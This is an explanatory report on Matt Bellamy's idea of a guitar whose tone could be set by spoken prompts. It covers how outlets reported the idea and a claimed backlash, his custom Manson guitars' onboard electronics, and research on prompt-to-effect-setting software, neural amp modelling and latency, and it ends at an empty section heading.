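# Matt Bellamy's idea for an AI guitar controlled by voice, and the criticism of it

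## What Bellamy said and what was reported about it

Matt Bellamy, the singer and guitarist of the English rock trio Muse, told the guitar website Guitar.com in November 2026 that he would like to explore building AI into guitars, so that players could tell the instrument in ordinary words how it should sound. He has not built such a guitar. RadarOnline, an American celebrity news site, nevertheless called the idea a "plan" and reported that it had set off a backlash. How far the evidence supports either claim depends partly on what guitarists mean by "sound".

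Bellamy, born in 1978, formed Muse with schoolmates in Teignmouth, on the Devon coast, and the band released their first album in 1999. ETNow's *Muse FOH Engineer Marc Carolan Relies on Fourier Audio transform.engine* (2026), a trade article about the band's concert sound, reports that their awards include two Grammys and that they have sold over 30 million albums. The tour for their tenth album, *The Wow! Signal*, crossed North America in July and August 2026 and had reached Europe by the time the interview became news. The magazine *Total Guitar* named Bellamy guitarist of the decade in 2010, so a remark about letting a machine find the sound carries more weight from him than it would from a singer who only plays simple chords.

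### The remarks

Two American outlets reported parts of the Guitar.com interview in English, and the quotations here come from them. *Muse Frontman Matt Bellamy Under Fire Over AI Guitar Plan* (Tinney, 2026), published by RadarOnline on 22 November, quoted Bellamy as saying that he liked the idea of trying to build AI into guitars, so that a player could "prompt a guitar to sound a certain way". A prompt is a typed or spoken request to an AI system in ordinary words. After an ellipsis, Tinney's quotation continues with "I'd like to explore that."

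A second fragment appeared the next day in a story that Will Mendelson wrote for iHeart, the American radio company. In it Bellamy says you can "talk to your guitar and tell it how you want it to sound", and compares the idea with AI-powered synthesizers that produce a tone in seconds. Real Rock 105.7 in North Carolina published the story as *Muse's Matt Bellamy Has His Sights Set On An AI-Powered Guitar* (2026), and Rock 101 (2026) in New Hampshire and 107.9 KBPI (2026) in Colorado ran it under the same headline. A search for the news therefore turns up several copies of one report, which together are no stronger evidence than a single copy.

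Gaytán (2026), in *Matt Bellamy de Muse quiere crear una guitarra con inteligencia artificial*, written for the Mexican radio station Alfa 91.3, gives background that helps explain the comparison with synthesizers. A synthesizer makes its sound from circuits or software, and the player shapes that sound with controls that can include dozens of knobs and menus. Bellamy owns a large collection of synthesizers, and finding one particular sound can take him several hours. He would like to shorten the search by asking for the sound by voice or in text. The same idea extends to the guitar, where the player would describe a texture or an effect and the instrument would adjust itself to produce it.

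According to Gaytán, Bellamy also admitted that the technology still has limits, above all in sound quality. He sees promise in combining digital systems with analogue instruments. An ordinary electric guitar is analogue because it puts out a continuously varying voltage, which a digital device has to convert into numbers before processing it. Bellamy's position is more guarded than the headlines suggest, since he was guessing at a way to avoid losing hours and acknowledged a flaw in it himself.

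### From an idea to a "plan"

The Italian press had reported the news by 20 November, the date of the first of two Muse concerts in Milan. Zazoom's *Matt Bellamy ha un desiderio* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a story in *Metropolitan Magazine*, presented it as a wish. Mendelson's first sentence says Bellamy has "an idea for the future of guitar technology", although the headline says he has his sights set on the guitar. Gaytán's headline says he wants to create the guitar, but the article explains that for now it is only an idea he would like to explore.

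Tinney's RadarOnline article made the strongest claim about the idea. Its headline calls it a "plan", and its first sentence has Bellamy "revealing ambitions to develop a guitar" that obeys speech, though a subheading further down calls it only a "dream". Bellamy himself talked in terms of liking, trying and exploring. A plan to develop a product would ordinarily come with some sign of development, such as a prototype, a partner company, a price or a date. Gaytán states that no instrument of this kind by Bellamy exists. Neither Gaytán nor Mendelson gives a partner, a price or a date, nor do any appear in Tinney's quotes from Bellamy.

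One good reason to take the remark as more than idle talk is that Bellamy owns Manson Guitar Works, the company that makes his guitars. A month before the AI story, Astley-Brown (2026), in the *Guitar World* interview *That pedal sounded amazing*, described him as using the firm to update Muse's sound and build instruments for other players. An earlier Guitar.com interview about Manson, *I wanted a guitar that would lead me down a path*, takes its title from his wish for an instrument suited to "21st-century music". With a workshop and a taste for odd instruments, he could act on "I'd like to explore that" sooner than most musicians could. But the forthcoming model in Astley-Brown's article is a signature guitar for Graham Coxon of the band Blur, and neither Gaytán nor Mendelson reports that Manson is working on an AI guitar.

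### The evidence for a backlash

Tinney's article opens with "fresh outrage". Its account of the outrage relies on what appears to be one person, whom Tinney calls "a music industry source", then "the insider", then "the source". The social media version of the headline attributes the backlash to "insiders".

The central claim is the anonymous source's statement that "there's been a huge backlash to Matt's comments in online forums". In the two parts of the article that deal with the reaction, Tinney names no forum, links to no thread, quotes no post and gives no number, and no guitarist or fan speaks under their own name. The omission is curious because public forum posts are easy to copy, usually with a date and username. Relying on an anonymous source is reasonable for a record company's private discussions, but it is a poor substitute for linking to a public web page. Tinney's link for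 the interview goes only to the front page of Guitar.com, whereas Mendelson's goes to the site's news item on the AI guitar.

The grammar of the quotations also counts against the claim. Apart from the sentence about forums and a remark that Bellamy is "now quite rightly under fire", the source mostly describes reactions that have yet to happen. Many guitarists "would be horrified", fans would have questions "if Matt started relying on artificial intelligence", and the idea "won't sit comfortably with everyone". Someone who had just read pages of angry posts would have had less need for such predictions. The words "quite rightly" also show that the source agrees with the objection that speaking to a guitar threatens musicianship. That objection deserves an answer however many people hold it, but one person's holding it is little evidence that many others do.

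Neither of the reports that followed on 23 November corroborates the story. Mendelson does not mention a backlash. Nor does Gaytán, who closes by asking how far technology can go without replacing the creativity of the person behind the instrument. That is the writer's own question, not a report of anyone's anger. The lack of any mention is weak evidence, since both pieces are short and iHeart's stations had little reason to look for criticism of Muse, who were on the bill of iHeart's own festival in September. Meta also launched an AI agent called Muse in September 2026, and according to headlines listed by Zazoom, the band then changed its name on social media. A search for "Muse" and "AI" together now returns many results unrelated to guitars.

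The claim is still plausible, because guitarists have publicly objected when other people in the business praised AI. Bud Cole, the chief executive of the guitar maker Fender, told the technology magazine *T3* that AI would "help create a whole new world of guitar players". Owen, the news editor of GuitarWorld.com, reported that Cole's wording about cover music had drawn criticism from the guitar community. Owen made that report under his own name and tied the criticism to particular words, though some of the anger may have come from Fender's already unpopular legal campaign to protect the body shape of its Stratocaster. Some people on guitar forums very likely disliked Bellamy's idea too, but the only support for "huge" is the anonymous source's word, with no reaction from a named musician.

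### The signal chain, and what a prompt could change in it

Whether the idea would do what the anonymous source fears depends on which part of a guitar's sound the AI would control. An electric guitar is nearly silent on its own. What an audience hears has passed along a signal chain, the path from the strings to the loudspeaker, which usually runs in this order:

1. The player plucks a string and holds it down at some point along the neck. The string's length, tension and weight fix how fast it vibrates.
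2. A pickup, which is a magnet inside a coil of fine wire, sits under the strings and turns their vibration into a weak electrical signal. Knobs on the guitar can make this signal quieter or duller.
3. The signal goes through one or more effects. An effect is a device or program that alters the signal, for instance by distorting it, adding echo or shifting its pitch. Many effects come as pedals that the player works with a foot.
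4. An amplifier strengthens the signal and colours it further, through controls for bass and treble and through distortion of its own when the player turns it up.
5. A loudspeaker turns the signal into moving air.

The order of the devices changes the sound. Distortion followed by echo gives separate repeats of a distorted note, while echo followed by distortion tends to blur the repeats together. A guitarist looking for a sound therefore has to choose the devices, put them in order and set every knob on each, which can take an evening.

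All of this work goes into tone, the character of the sound as distinct from the notes. The open A string of a guitar vibrates 110 times a second, and more faintly at 220, 330, 440 and so on. A listener hears the 110 as the note, and hears the relative strength of the higher vibrations, and the way they swell and die away, as the tone. The player can therefore change the tone while the note remains an A. Turning up the treble strengthens the higher vibrations and makes the sound brighter. Distortion flattens the peaks of the electrical wave, which creates additional high vibrations and makes the sound rougher.

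Players can store a tone they like as a preset, a set of effect and amplifier settings that they can recall at once. Synthesizers have presets too, and MusicRadar's *Matt Bellamy has an Arturia Prophet V synth built into his guitar* describes an instrument that lets Bellamy call up on stage the preset Muse used to record "The Dark Side". Presets only recall settings that somebody has already found, so Bellamy imagines a prompt that would make the machine find them, which is the part of the job that takes him hours.

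No setting controls the part of a guitarist's tone that comes from the hands. Premier Guitar's *The Gig Behind the Gig* (2026) describes how Poison guitarist C.C. DeVille bought exactly the same equipment as Eddie Van Halen and still sounded like himself. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled comparison, but there is good reason to believe it. How hard and where the player strikes the string, and how the other hand presses and shakes it, all change the vibration before the pickup registers it. Software that processes the signal from the pickup onward starts with a sound the hands have already shaped.

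This report distinguishes two kinds of AI. Prompt-to-tone software turns a request in words into effect and amplifier settings, while the guitarist still plays every note. A generative music system produces the notes, the accompaniment or the finished audio itself. Fortune (2026) describes a songwriter named Smith who uses a generative system. He hums a song into his phone, uploads the recording with prompts about instrumentation, mood and style, and gets back a synthetic track. A convincing demo can take him 50 to 150 attempts and a lot of editing, and he then plays it to session musicians to show them what he has in mind. Smith insists that the words and the tune are his own, which is fair, but the application supplies the performance on the track.

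Bellamy's quoted remarks all fit prompt-to-tone. He talks about prompting a guitar "to sound a certain way" and telling it "how you want it to sound", but never about telling it what to play. His comparison with synthesizers also fits, because someone still has to press the keys after a synthesizer's tone is set. The paraphrases are less precise. Mendelson writes that the instrument would "create sounds" from spoken prompts, and Tinney writes that guitarists would "generate sounds" by verbal instruction. Since "sounds" can mean either tones or finished music, a hurried reader could picture a guitar that plays itself. The anonymous source seems to lean towards that reading when warning of "something that could have been generated by a machine".

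The boundary is not always clear, as Bellamy's equipment shows. He often uses pitch shifters, which move a played note up or down, and arpeggiators, which break a held chord into a run of single notes. A guitar that could use such effects might respond to a request for a tone by producing notes the player had not played, although the player's chord would still trigger them and they would stop when the chord did.

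## The electronics already built into Bellamy's guitars

Bellamy has played guitars with built-in effects since 2001, and in 2019 he toured with one that contained a computer. An AI guitar would therefore be a smaller change for him than for most players. On all of these guitars, someone chooses the settings beforehand or Bellamy changes them by touch during the song. In November 2026, he proposed doing some of this by voice.

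### Knobs, ribbons and touchpads

In *Matt Bellamy's custom Manson guitars* (Williams, 2015), the Devon guitar maker Hugh Manson explains how he built the guitars. The first was the Delorean of 2001, which has a poplar body under sheets of bare aluminium. Manson built in two effects that guitarists normally keep on the floor: a Z.Vex Fuzz Factory, which produces a harsh distortion, and an MXR Phase 90, which gives the sound a slow swirl. He put two of the Fuzz Factory's five controls on the front of the guitar and left the other three inside the body, where Bellamy could hardly adjust them mid-song.

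Bellamy wanted a later black guitar to have a DigiTech Whammy built in, a pedal that slides the pitch of a note up or down by as much as two octaves. The pedal needed more current than a guitar could supply, so Manson left it out and gave Bellamy a remote control for it. Ron Joyce, who designs Manson's more complicated electronics, fitted a ribbon controller, a touch-sensitive strip like those on some keyboards. Bellamy could control the Whammy through MIDI by running a finger along the strip.

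MIDI is a standard for sending control messages between instruments, and two types of message matter here. A note message gives the number of a note (45 for the open A string) and how hard the player struck it. A control message gives the number of a setting and a value for it, usually from 0 to 127. The messages contain no sound. The device that receives them makes or alters the sound, and a lighting desk can use the same messages to dim the stage lights.

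Bellamy next asked Manson to build a Korg Kaoss Pad, a tabletop effects unit controlled by moving a finger over a square touchpad, into a guitar. Manson again said no, because the unit was too big, ran on the wrong voltage and contained a lot that no guitarist would use. Joyce took a Kaoss Pad away and returned a couple of weeks later with a working controller, made from what Manson remembered as "a couple of bits of Veroboard covered in paperclips". The glass is the only Korg part in the finished guitar. The *Korg Kaoss Pad* page on MuseWiki, a fan-run site, dates the first of these guitars to the tour that began in summer 2006, five years after the Delorean.

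The pad locates a fingertip by two coordinates and sends each as a separate control message. What the messages change depends on the program the Kaoss Pad is running. With a filter, the horizontal position typically sets the frequency above which the filter removes vibrations, so sliding a finger to the right makes a dull sound brighter. The vertical position sets how strongly the filter emphasises vibrations near that frequency. With an echo program, the horizontal position typically sets the time between repeats and the vertical position sets how prominent they are. Guitar World's *Manson MB-1 Guitar is Muse Guitarist Matt Bellamy's Secret Weapon* (2011) describes him opening and closing a filter and stretching and shortening an echo in this way.

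Bellamy has to take a finger off the strings to use the pad, and a sustainer in the guitar makes up for that. It creates a magnetic field that keeps a string vibrating for as long as he holds the note down. He can hold a note with one hand and change its tone with the other, adjusting two settings at once.

Premier Guitar's *Rig Rundown*, a tour of the band's recent stage equipment, explains that the guitar has only the controller and that the Kaoss Pad itself sits in a rack elsewhere, though many fans believe the guitar contains the whole unit. Bellamy's technician, Chris Whitemyer, buys every model that turns up on eBay. Premier Guitar's *How to Install a MIDI Pad in Your Guitar* says that others had onboard pads before Bellamy, although he claimed in *I wanted a guitar that would lead me down a path* that Muse were "probably the first". Manson also recalled an earlier attempt, which he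 thought was Beck's, that relied on gaffer tape and cables. Bellamy's guitars made the idea famous and tidy enough to play every night.

### The guitar with a computer inside

By 2019 the computer could also go into the guitar. Muse had recorded "The Dark Side" with the Prophet V, a program from the French company Arturia that imitates the Prophet synthesizers of the 1970s and 1980s. Bellamy wanted to play the same program from his guitar on tour while walking around. Whitemyer looked for a way to take the separate computer "out of the picture". The fullest account of what followed comes from Fishman, the American pickup company that supplied one of the parts, and is naturally flattering. MusicRadar's account uses many of the same quotations, so it adds little independent confirmation.

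The finished guitar was a custom Manson, and it worked like this:

1. Bellamy plucks a string, and a Fishman TriplePlay pickup senses the vibration of each string separately.
2. The TriplePlay's electronics work out which note the string is sounding and how strongly, and send the result as MIDI.
3. A small circuit board inside the guitar receives the MIDI. It runs ELK MusicOS, an operating system for musical instruments from the Swedish company MIND Music Labs.
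4. The Prophet V, running on that board, plays the note with the studio preset.
5. The synthesizer's sound leaves the guitar for the amplification.

The converter passes on a note's pitch and strength but discards most of the other detail that a guitarist's hands put into the vibration. The synthesizer then generates a new tone, so the string serves as a kind of keyboard. The 2019 guitar thus went further from the sound of a plucked string than an AI guitar would need to if the AI only adjusted distortion or echo.

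The weak point of such a system is latency, the delay between plucking a string and hearing the processed sound. Sound on Sound, a British recording magazine, says that converting a string's pitch into MIDI has two inherent limitations, occasional wrong notes and a delay that varies with pitch. The electronics have to measure part of the vibration before they can identify the note, which takes longer on a low string because it vibrates more slowly. The synthesizer then adds its own delay. A guitarist who hears each note late will start to drag behind the drummer or have to play early to compensate.

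ELK was meant to keep the computer's share of that delay small. Carl (2018), in *MIND Music Labs releases Music Operating System ELK*, reported that the company promised very low latency on ordinary processors, whereas instrument makers had relied on dedicated chips. Fishman describes the latency of Bellamy's guitar as extremely low but gives no figure. Bellamy used the guitar on stage, in time with a band, for a whole tour, which is better evidence that the delay was small.

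The work took about four weeks. The companies first met at the 2019 NAMM Show, an annual music trade fair in California, where they plugged a guitar with a TriplePlay into an ELK board and found that the two were compatible. Days after the fair, MIND's chief technology officer, Stefano Zambon, flew to Fishman's headquarters in Massachusetts to work out how to fit the board into a guitar. Whitemyer received the instrument a week before the tour. He left it running for four hours, switched it off and on at least fifty times and bounced it off a mattress.

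Nobody had told Bellamy about the project, in case it failed. On 22 February, seven songs into the opening night in Houston, Whitemyer handed him the guitar and said he could walk as far as he liked. Whitemyer remembers Bellamy replying, "Oh, Cool!"

The work took only four weeks because the pickup, the operating system and the synthesizer already existed, and the companies just had to join them together and fit them into a guitar. Similarly, a team like this one could probably build a one-off AI guitar within months if another company already had software that turned words into settings. That estimate doesn't include the time needed to write the software.

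General-purpose computers cause their own problems on stage. Chris Wolstenholme, Muse's bassist, plays "Madness" on an instrument that Manson built around a PC the size of a deck of cards. According to Premier Guitar's *Rig Rundown*, his technician switches it on three songs early so that Windows has time to start.

### The Whammy guitar and its price

Bellamy eventually got the guitar that Manson had called impossible. In Guitar World's *As long as the guitar can keep up with making interesting sounds* (2020), he described a guitar with the components of a Whammy pedal and a Kaoss Pad screen built in. He had played it on the 2019 tour, in the solo of "Break It to Me". An ordinary electric guitar's whammy bar is a lever on the bridge that bends the pitch by loosening or tightening the strings. Bellamy can instead bend the pitch electronically by touching the screen, by up to two octaves in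 either direction, and can tap the screen to make the pitch jump in rhythm.

The design also answered a complaint from some buyers of the earlier touchpad guitars, who had not realised that the pad did nothing until they connected it to a synthesizer or effects unit. Bellamy wanted a guitar that would do something impressive straight out of the box, and he hoped that smaller components would one day let him do without external equipment. An AI guitar would fit that ambition.

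He could not sell the Whammy guitar, however, because each one took a month or two to build. In MusicRadar's *Matt Bellamy reveals plans for Manson Guitar Works pedals*, also from 2020, he put the cost at about £10,000 and said that making it meant taking the pedal's components apart. For comparison, the technology site Engadget gave a starting price of £2,999 for the MB-1, his signature model with a touchpad. Bellamy hoped to work with DigiTech to bring the Whammy guitar down to "the 2000 range", but did not say whether he meant pounds or dollars.

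Much of that cost was evidently labour, which an AI guitar could avoid. Manson could skip the dismantling by using a circuit board designed for the purpose, although designing one also costs money and only pays off over many guitars. Very expensive Bellamy guitars also have a small market. Jef, writing for the equipment site Gearnews, reported that Manson had sold out of a £30,000 replica of the black guitar that included its built-in effects and scratches. A few wealthy fans might pay a similar price for an AI guitar, but most players could not afford it.

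### What Manson Guitar Works can and cannot supply

Bellamy bought a majority share of Manson Guitar Works, an acquisition Guitar World reported on 10 June 2019. Hugh Manson was moving into semi-retirement as a consultant, and Bellamy said he was keeping a business going just down the road from his old school. Adrian Ashton, whom the retailer guitarguitar describes as chief executive and co-owner, runs the company day to day. In 2020 it had four or five employees, by Bellamy's count, and the larger manufacturer Cort built its cheaper models.

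In the October 2026 interview with Astley-Brown, Bellamy recalled a pedal that impressed him so much that he used it in that night's show and thought, "I need this on the guitar". For two decades he had asked Hugh Manson to build devices he liked into his guitars. He now makes such requests to his own company, as its majority owner. Bellamy also explained in the interview why mistakes are an important part of his playing, and software that only set the tone would leave him free to make them.

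The firm's recent products are more conventional than Bellamy's stage guitars. *Matt Bellamy played in a ’60s covers band with Graham Coxon* (Horsley, 2026) covered the launch of Coxon's signature guitars on 20 November, in the same week as the AI story. Coxon's guitars have sustainers, and one has a kill switch, which cuts the sound for a stuttering effect. Bellamy's guitars had both devices by 2011.

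These products also took a long time. Bellamy was talking about a Coxon guitar in 2020, six years before it appeared. He also mentioned effects pedals that year, but *Fuzz Revelation* (Curwen, 2026) didn't review Manson's first, the Supermassive Black Fuzz, until February 2026. Another British firm, ThorpyFX, built it. Manson can evidently help make a strange guitar for its owner in a few weeks, but products for the public, with a warranty and a sensible price, have tended to take years.

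Bellamy has a workshop, a name that guitarists associate with odd electronics, and people who know how to power circuits inside a guitar and stop them humming. Reverb's *A Closer Look at the High-Tech Mattocasters of Muse's Matt Bellamy* counts more than 50 custom guitars that Manson has built for him. For a voice-controlled guitar he would still need AI software. One program would have to recognise speech, and another would have to learn which settings match words such as "warm" or "glassy". MIND supplied the operating system for the 2019 guitar and Arturia supplied the synthesizer, and Bellamy would almost certainly have to find a partner for the AI as well.

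### What the hands do, and what a request could do

The older guitars present a further obstacle. The knobs of an analogue fuzz inside a wooden body are physical parts, and software cannot turn them without a motor or a redesigned circuit. Assuming that Manson solved that, a spoken request could take over different things on each instrument:

| Guitar | What Bellamy controls by hand | What a spoken request could change |
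|---|---|---|
| Delorean, 2001 | The notes, and two of the fuzz's five controls | The three controls inside the body, and the speed of the swirl |
| Touchpad guitars, from 2006 | The notes, and two settings of an effect at a time | Which effect the pad works, and how far a swipe moves each setting |
| "The Dark Side" guitar, 2019 | The notes, and how hard he plays them | The synthesizer's preset |
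| Whammy guitar, 2019 | The notes, and the shift in pitch from moment to moment | The range of the shift, such as one octave instead of two |

Bellamy or his crew would normally do nearly everything in the right-hand column before a song begins. Speech would be a poor substitute for the gestures in the middle column. A swipe across the pad can brighten a note over exactly two beats and then stop, and no spoken instruction is that quick or precise. Bellamy also sings for much of a concert, which would make it hard to talk to a guitar. Premier Guitar reports that Whitemyer labels the controls on Bellamy's main guitar so that Bellamy only has to think about the vocal.

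A spoken request would be more useful in the studio or at rehearsal, where nobody minds if the first attempt is wrong. The AI would still need good sounds to work with. Bellamy's stage sound now comes mostly from an amp modeller, a digital device that imitates amplifiers, and he wanted it to imitate only his own. Whitemyer spent 63 days capturing about 35 of them.

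## How a request in words becomes a guitar sound

Bellamy has published no design for an AI guitar. What follows is how one could work, using methods that researchers and manufacturers have already built. There are four steps:

1. A microphone picks up the player's voice, and a speech recogniser turns it into text.
2. A program interprets the text, working out which effects the player wants, in what order and with what character.
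3. That program, or another one, chooses a value for every control on those effects.
4. An amp modeller loads the values and applies them to the signal from the strings while the guitarist plays.

A player who typed the request would not need the speech recogniser, which is likely to be the least reliable part of the system on a loud stage.

### A worked example

Suppose a guitarist asks for "dark fuzz with a dotted-eighth echo at 120 beats per minute". The program can calculate the echo time from the request. A beat lasts 60,000 ÷ 120 = 500 milliseconds. If the beat is a quarter note, as it usually is in rock, an eighth note lasts 250 milliseconds, and the dot lengthens it by half, to 375 milliseconds. Any program that follows this convention will get the same number. But the guitarist hasn't said how loud the repeats should be or how quickly they should fade, so the program has to choose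 those values.

"Fuzz" is looser, since it names a whole family of harsh distortions. "Dark" means that the high frequencies are weak, but it has no single correct value. A filter could remove everything above 3,000 vibrations a second or everything above 1,500, and a guitarist might call either result dark. The filter also usually belongs after the fuzz, because a filter placed before it could not remove the high frequencies that the distortion adds, and the sound might end up brighter than the player wanted.

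People disagree about how such requests should sound even when they work the controls themselves. In *One Prompt, Many Sounds*, Stylianou, Francombe and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people 120 written requests about sound, each paired with a recording. The participants moved a cursor around a square, which changed the balance of bass, middle and treble, until they thought the sound fitted the words. They nearly agreed on some requests, but their answers to the most disputed one spread over an area about eleven times as large as their answers to the least disputed. The group was small and the recordings were of the kind people play at home, such as films and audiobooks, though guitarists often disagree about tone too.

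Software that returns one setting for "dark" is therefore guessing. It could offer three versions and let the player pick, or keep a record of which settings the player has accepted before. A record would suit Bellamy because he would be the only person giving his guitar instructions.

### Choosing the settings

Researchers have tried three main ways to turn words into settings: looking up a labelled preset, adjusting the controls until the sound matches the words, and having a language model write the values.

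Looking up a preset is the most cautious of these methods, because the result is always a sound that somebody once wanted. *TimberAgent* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,063 guitar presets and tested a search of them with 204 queries. In the main test, each query was a recording, and the software looked for the preset with the most similar texture of sound. On average, 52% of the control values in the preset it found were within 0.1 of the correct value, compared with 47% for a plain search of the presets' written labels.

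The written search depended heavily on accurate descriptions. When the researchers replaced them with the phrase "warm guitar tone", the search's error rose about eightfold, presumably because the phrase fits so many presets. They also asked 26 listeners to rate guitar solos out of 100. Their system averaged 72, against 52 for settings tuned by hand. He and colleagues have no record of who did the tuning or how long it took, so the result is not good evidence that the system can beat a skilled guitarist.

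Adjusting the controls until the sound matches the words requires a way to measure the match. *Text2FX* (Chu, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) uses CLAP, a neural network that other researchers had trained on recordings paired with written descriptions. CLAP converts a recording or a phrase into a long list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow. If the recording fits the phrase, their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The mismatch is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is 0 for a perfect match.

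The search begins with random settings. The software processes the recording, measures the mismatch, calculates how a small change to each control would affect that mismatch, and moves every control slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this 600 times, starts again from two more random positions, and keeps the best of the three results. In a second version of the method, the software looks for settings that change the sound in the direction from "not warm" to "warm", because it would otherwise barely change a recording that was already fairly warm.

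Chu and colleagues tested both versions by asking people to rate whether processed recordings of music and speech had moved towards the description or away from it. After removing unreliable answers, they had 924 evaluations from 167 listeners. The tests covered an equaliser, which raises or lowers chosen frequency bands, and reverb, which imitates the reflections of a room. With the equaliser, the two versions succeeded 48% and 45% of the time, compared with 22% for random settings. With reverb, they succeeded 52% and 53% of the time, but random settings reached 49%.

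The paper also reports that the better of the two versions succeeded 67% of the time for the equaliser and 74% of the time for reverb. The reverb result is no better than chance, because two independent random tries with a 49% chance each would also produce at least one success 74% of the time. For the equaliser, two random tries would produce a success only about 40% of the time, so the method does improve on chance there.

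A language model can skip the search and write the numbers directly. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Audio Effects Parameters from Natural Language?*, Doh, Koo and colleagues (2025) told several models to act as an expert audio engineer and reply only with values in a fixed format. In their example, a request for a "church" reverb on a guitar produced long decays for the low frequencies and very short ones for the high frequencies. Real churches behave roughly this way because air and soft surfaces absorb high frequencies faster.

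To score the models, Doh and colleagues used settings that members of the public had chosen for words such as "warm" and "bright". They applied both sets of values to the same recordings and measured how far apart the two collections of sounds were. These are the results for guitar, where a lower score is better:

| Source of the settings | Equaliser | Reverb |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.49 | 0.69 |
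| The search method of Chu and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, with no examples | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, with no examples | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B, with examples, program code and measurements of the recording | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Other people's settings for the same word | 0.07 | 0.05 |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was good with the equaliser but hardly better than chance with reverb. The researchers' explanation is that equalisers all work in much the same way, while reverbs vary a great deal in design, so general knowledge about reverbs is less useful. Five worked examples accounted for most of the improvement in Mistral's reverb score, so a company building an AI guitar would benefit from giving the model examples for the guitar's particular effects. But nobody listened to the results in this experiment, and the guitar scores all come from one ten-second recording.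 Current language models may also do considerably better.

Neither experiment tested the fuzz or the echo in the worked example. Later systems cover more of a guitarist's equipment. *FxSearcher* (2025) searches 26 settings across a chain of six effects, including distortion and delay (echo). It works by trial and error, so it can use effects that don't allow the calculation the earlier method needed. In *LLM2Fx-Tools*, a language model chooses the effects and their order as well as their settings.

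Players also seldom stop at one request. They hear the result and ask for it a little darker, and a language model that writes a complete new set of values may change something they liked. *InstructFX2FX* (Yu, Liessens Dujardin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by keeping the existing settings. The language model picks the effects and starting values, and a CLAP-guided search then adjusts the current values. The researchers tested the system on violin and piano recordings with pairs of requests, such as "warm" followed by "heavy". On nine of ten pairs, it came closer to the target than asking the language model again did.

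All ten pairs were equaliser words, though, and Yu and colleagues have yet to run a listening study. They also report that the search is erratic with distortion and delay, the effects a rock guitarist would ask about most. Their most practical idea is a slider that lets the user hear the stages between the old sound and the new one, since it is much easier to decide how much darker a sound should be by ear than in words.

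A sensible design for Bellamy would probably combine these methods. The software would look up a preset based on amplifiers his crew has already captured, calculate the echo time exactly, and use a language model only for small changes.

### What the amp modeller learns

Once the software has chosen the settings, an amp modeller applies them. Many modellers now contain a different kind of AI. In neural amp modelling, someone plays a test signal through a real amplifier and records the output. A neural network then learns to predict that output from the test signal. A program compares each prediction with the recording and adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the network responds to new playing much as the amplifier would.

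The technique is several years old. The network in *Deep Learning for Tube Amplifier Emulation* (2018) already ran faster than real time on an ordinary Intel processor. In *End-to-End Amp Modeling* (2024), Juvela, Damskägg and colleagues at the company Neural DSP trained a network on an amplifier across the full range of its knobs. In their listening test, the network matched a detailed simulation of the amplifier's circuit.

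Neural Amp Modeler (NAM) is free, open-source software designed by Steve Atkinson and available since 2019. TONE3000, a site where guitarists share models of amplifiers and pedals, developed the 2026 version, A2, with him and describes it in *NAM A2*. The larger form of A2 predicts each moment of output from roughly the last 6,350 samples of input, or 132 milliseconds of playing. An amplifier's response to a note depends partly on what it has just played, and the longer window captures more of that. The window covers only past input, so it does not delay the sound by 132 milliseconds.

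TONE3000 measures error by subtracting the model's output from the recording and dividing the energy of the difference by the energy of the recording. The median error across its library fell from 0.0062 with the previous version to 0.0033, or about a third of one percent, with A2.

The company also ran a blind listening test in which more than 1,000 people gave over 100,000 ratings. Each listener heard the real equipment and then rated several imitations, along with a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately dull version, which helped to identify careless listeners. A2 beat models from Neural DSP, IK Multimedia and Line 6. TONE3000 was testing its own product against its rivals' products, which is a reason for caution, but it has published the raw ratings. It also concedes that a test with recordings cannot show how a model feels to play.

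TONE3000's launch announcement, *Neural Amp Modeler Architecture 2*, says that a smaller form of A2 needs only half the capacity of a $3 chip. Guitar World's *A turning point for the industry* contrasts that with the high price of leading modellers. Some guitarists evidently couldn't wait for manufacturers to adopt it. In November, Weller (2026) reported in *Line 6 warns guitarists against hacking its amp modelers* that Line 6 had asked for patience ahead of an official launch.

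A2 takes in a guitar signal and puts out another signal, so it has no input for a word such as "dark". A typical NAM capture reproduces an amplifier with its knobs in one position, so to make the sound darker, the software that handles the request would have to load a different capture or add an equaliser. A pedal can therefore have an excellent neural amplifier but no way to handle requests, or handle requests without a neural amplifier.

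*Clean2FX* (2026) trains a model on matched recordings of clean and processed guitar, with a label that specifies which transformation to apply. The labels come from a fixed list, so this is still far from asking for a sound in ordinary words.

### Seconds for the request, milliseconds for the sound

An AI guitar would have two separate delays. The player can wait a few seconds for new settings between songs, but the sound of a plucked string has to arrive within milliseconds.

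Digital audio devices process sound in small blocks. At 48,000 samples a second, a block of 64 samples lasts about 1.3 milliseconds, the same delay as standing 46 centimetres further from the loudspeaker. A complete device takes longer, because it normally collects one block while playing another and has to convert the signal to numbers and back, but the total delay can stay at a few milliseconds. The neural network need not add much. According to TONE3000, the smaller form of A2 runs 316 times faster than real time on an Apple M5 processor, so it processes each block in about four millionths of a second.

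Handling the request is far slower. In *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)*, Naeem, Ruma and colleagues (2026) built a voice assistant that runs offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer small enough to fit in a guitar body. It took 0.7 seconds to detect and transcribe speech and another 1.8 seconds to run the language model, a total of 2.5 seconds, or five beats at 120 beats a minute.

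A full set of effect values could take much longer than that. The assistant's language model has 1.1 billion internal values, or parameters, and produces about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. If the settings for a reverb filled 200 tokens, the player would wait about 16 seconds. A model of that size might also choose poor settings. In the experiment by Doh and colleagues, a model with one billion parameters did worse than random values on the equaliser, while one with three billion did well. But on the Raspberry Pi, a model with 3.8 billion parameters produced fewer than three tokens a second, so the same reply would take over a minute.

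Newer small models may have eased this problem. A builder could also avoid it by having the guitar send the request to a phone or to a computer at the side of the stage. Alternatively, the guitar could look up a preset, which took He and colleagues about 4.5 milliseconds on a server that had prepared the data in advance.

Their system also runs the slow search outside the audio path. The software sends new values to the effects only after checking that they are within the permitted range, and the effects can then move to those values gradually to avoid a click or a buzz. The old sound continues while the search runs, so if the language model crashed, the guitarist could keep playing with the settings already in place. Bellamy's 2019 synthesizer guitar had no such separation, because its computer had to produce every note he played.

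### Loud stages and misheard words

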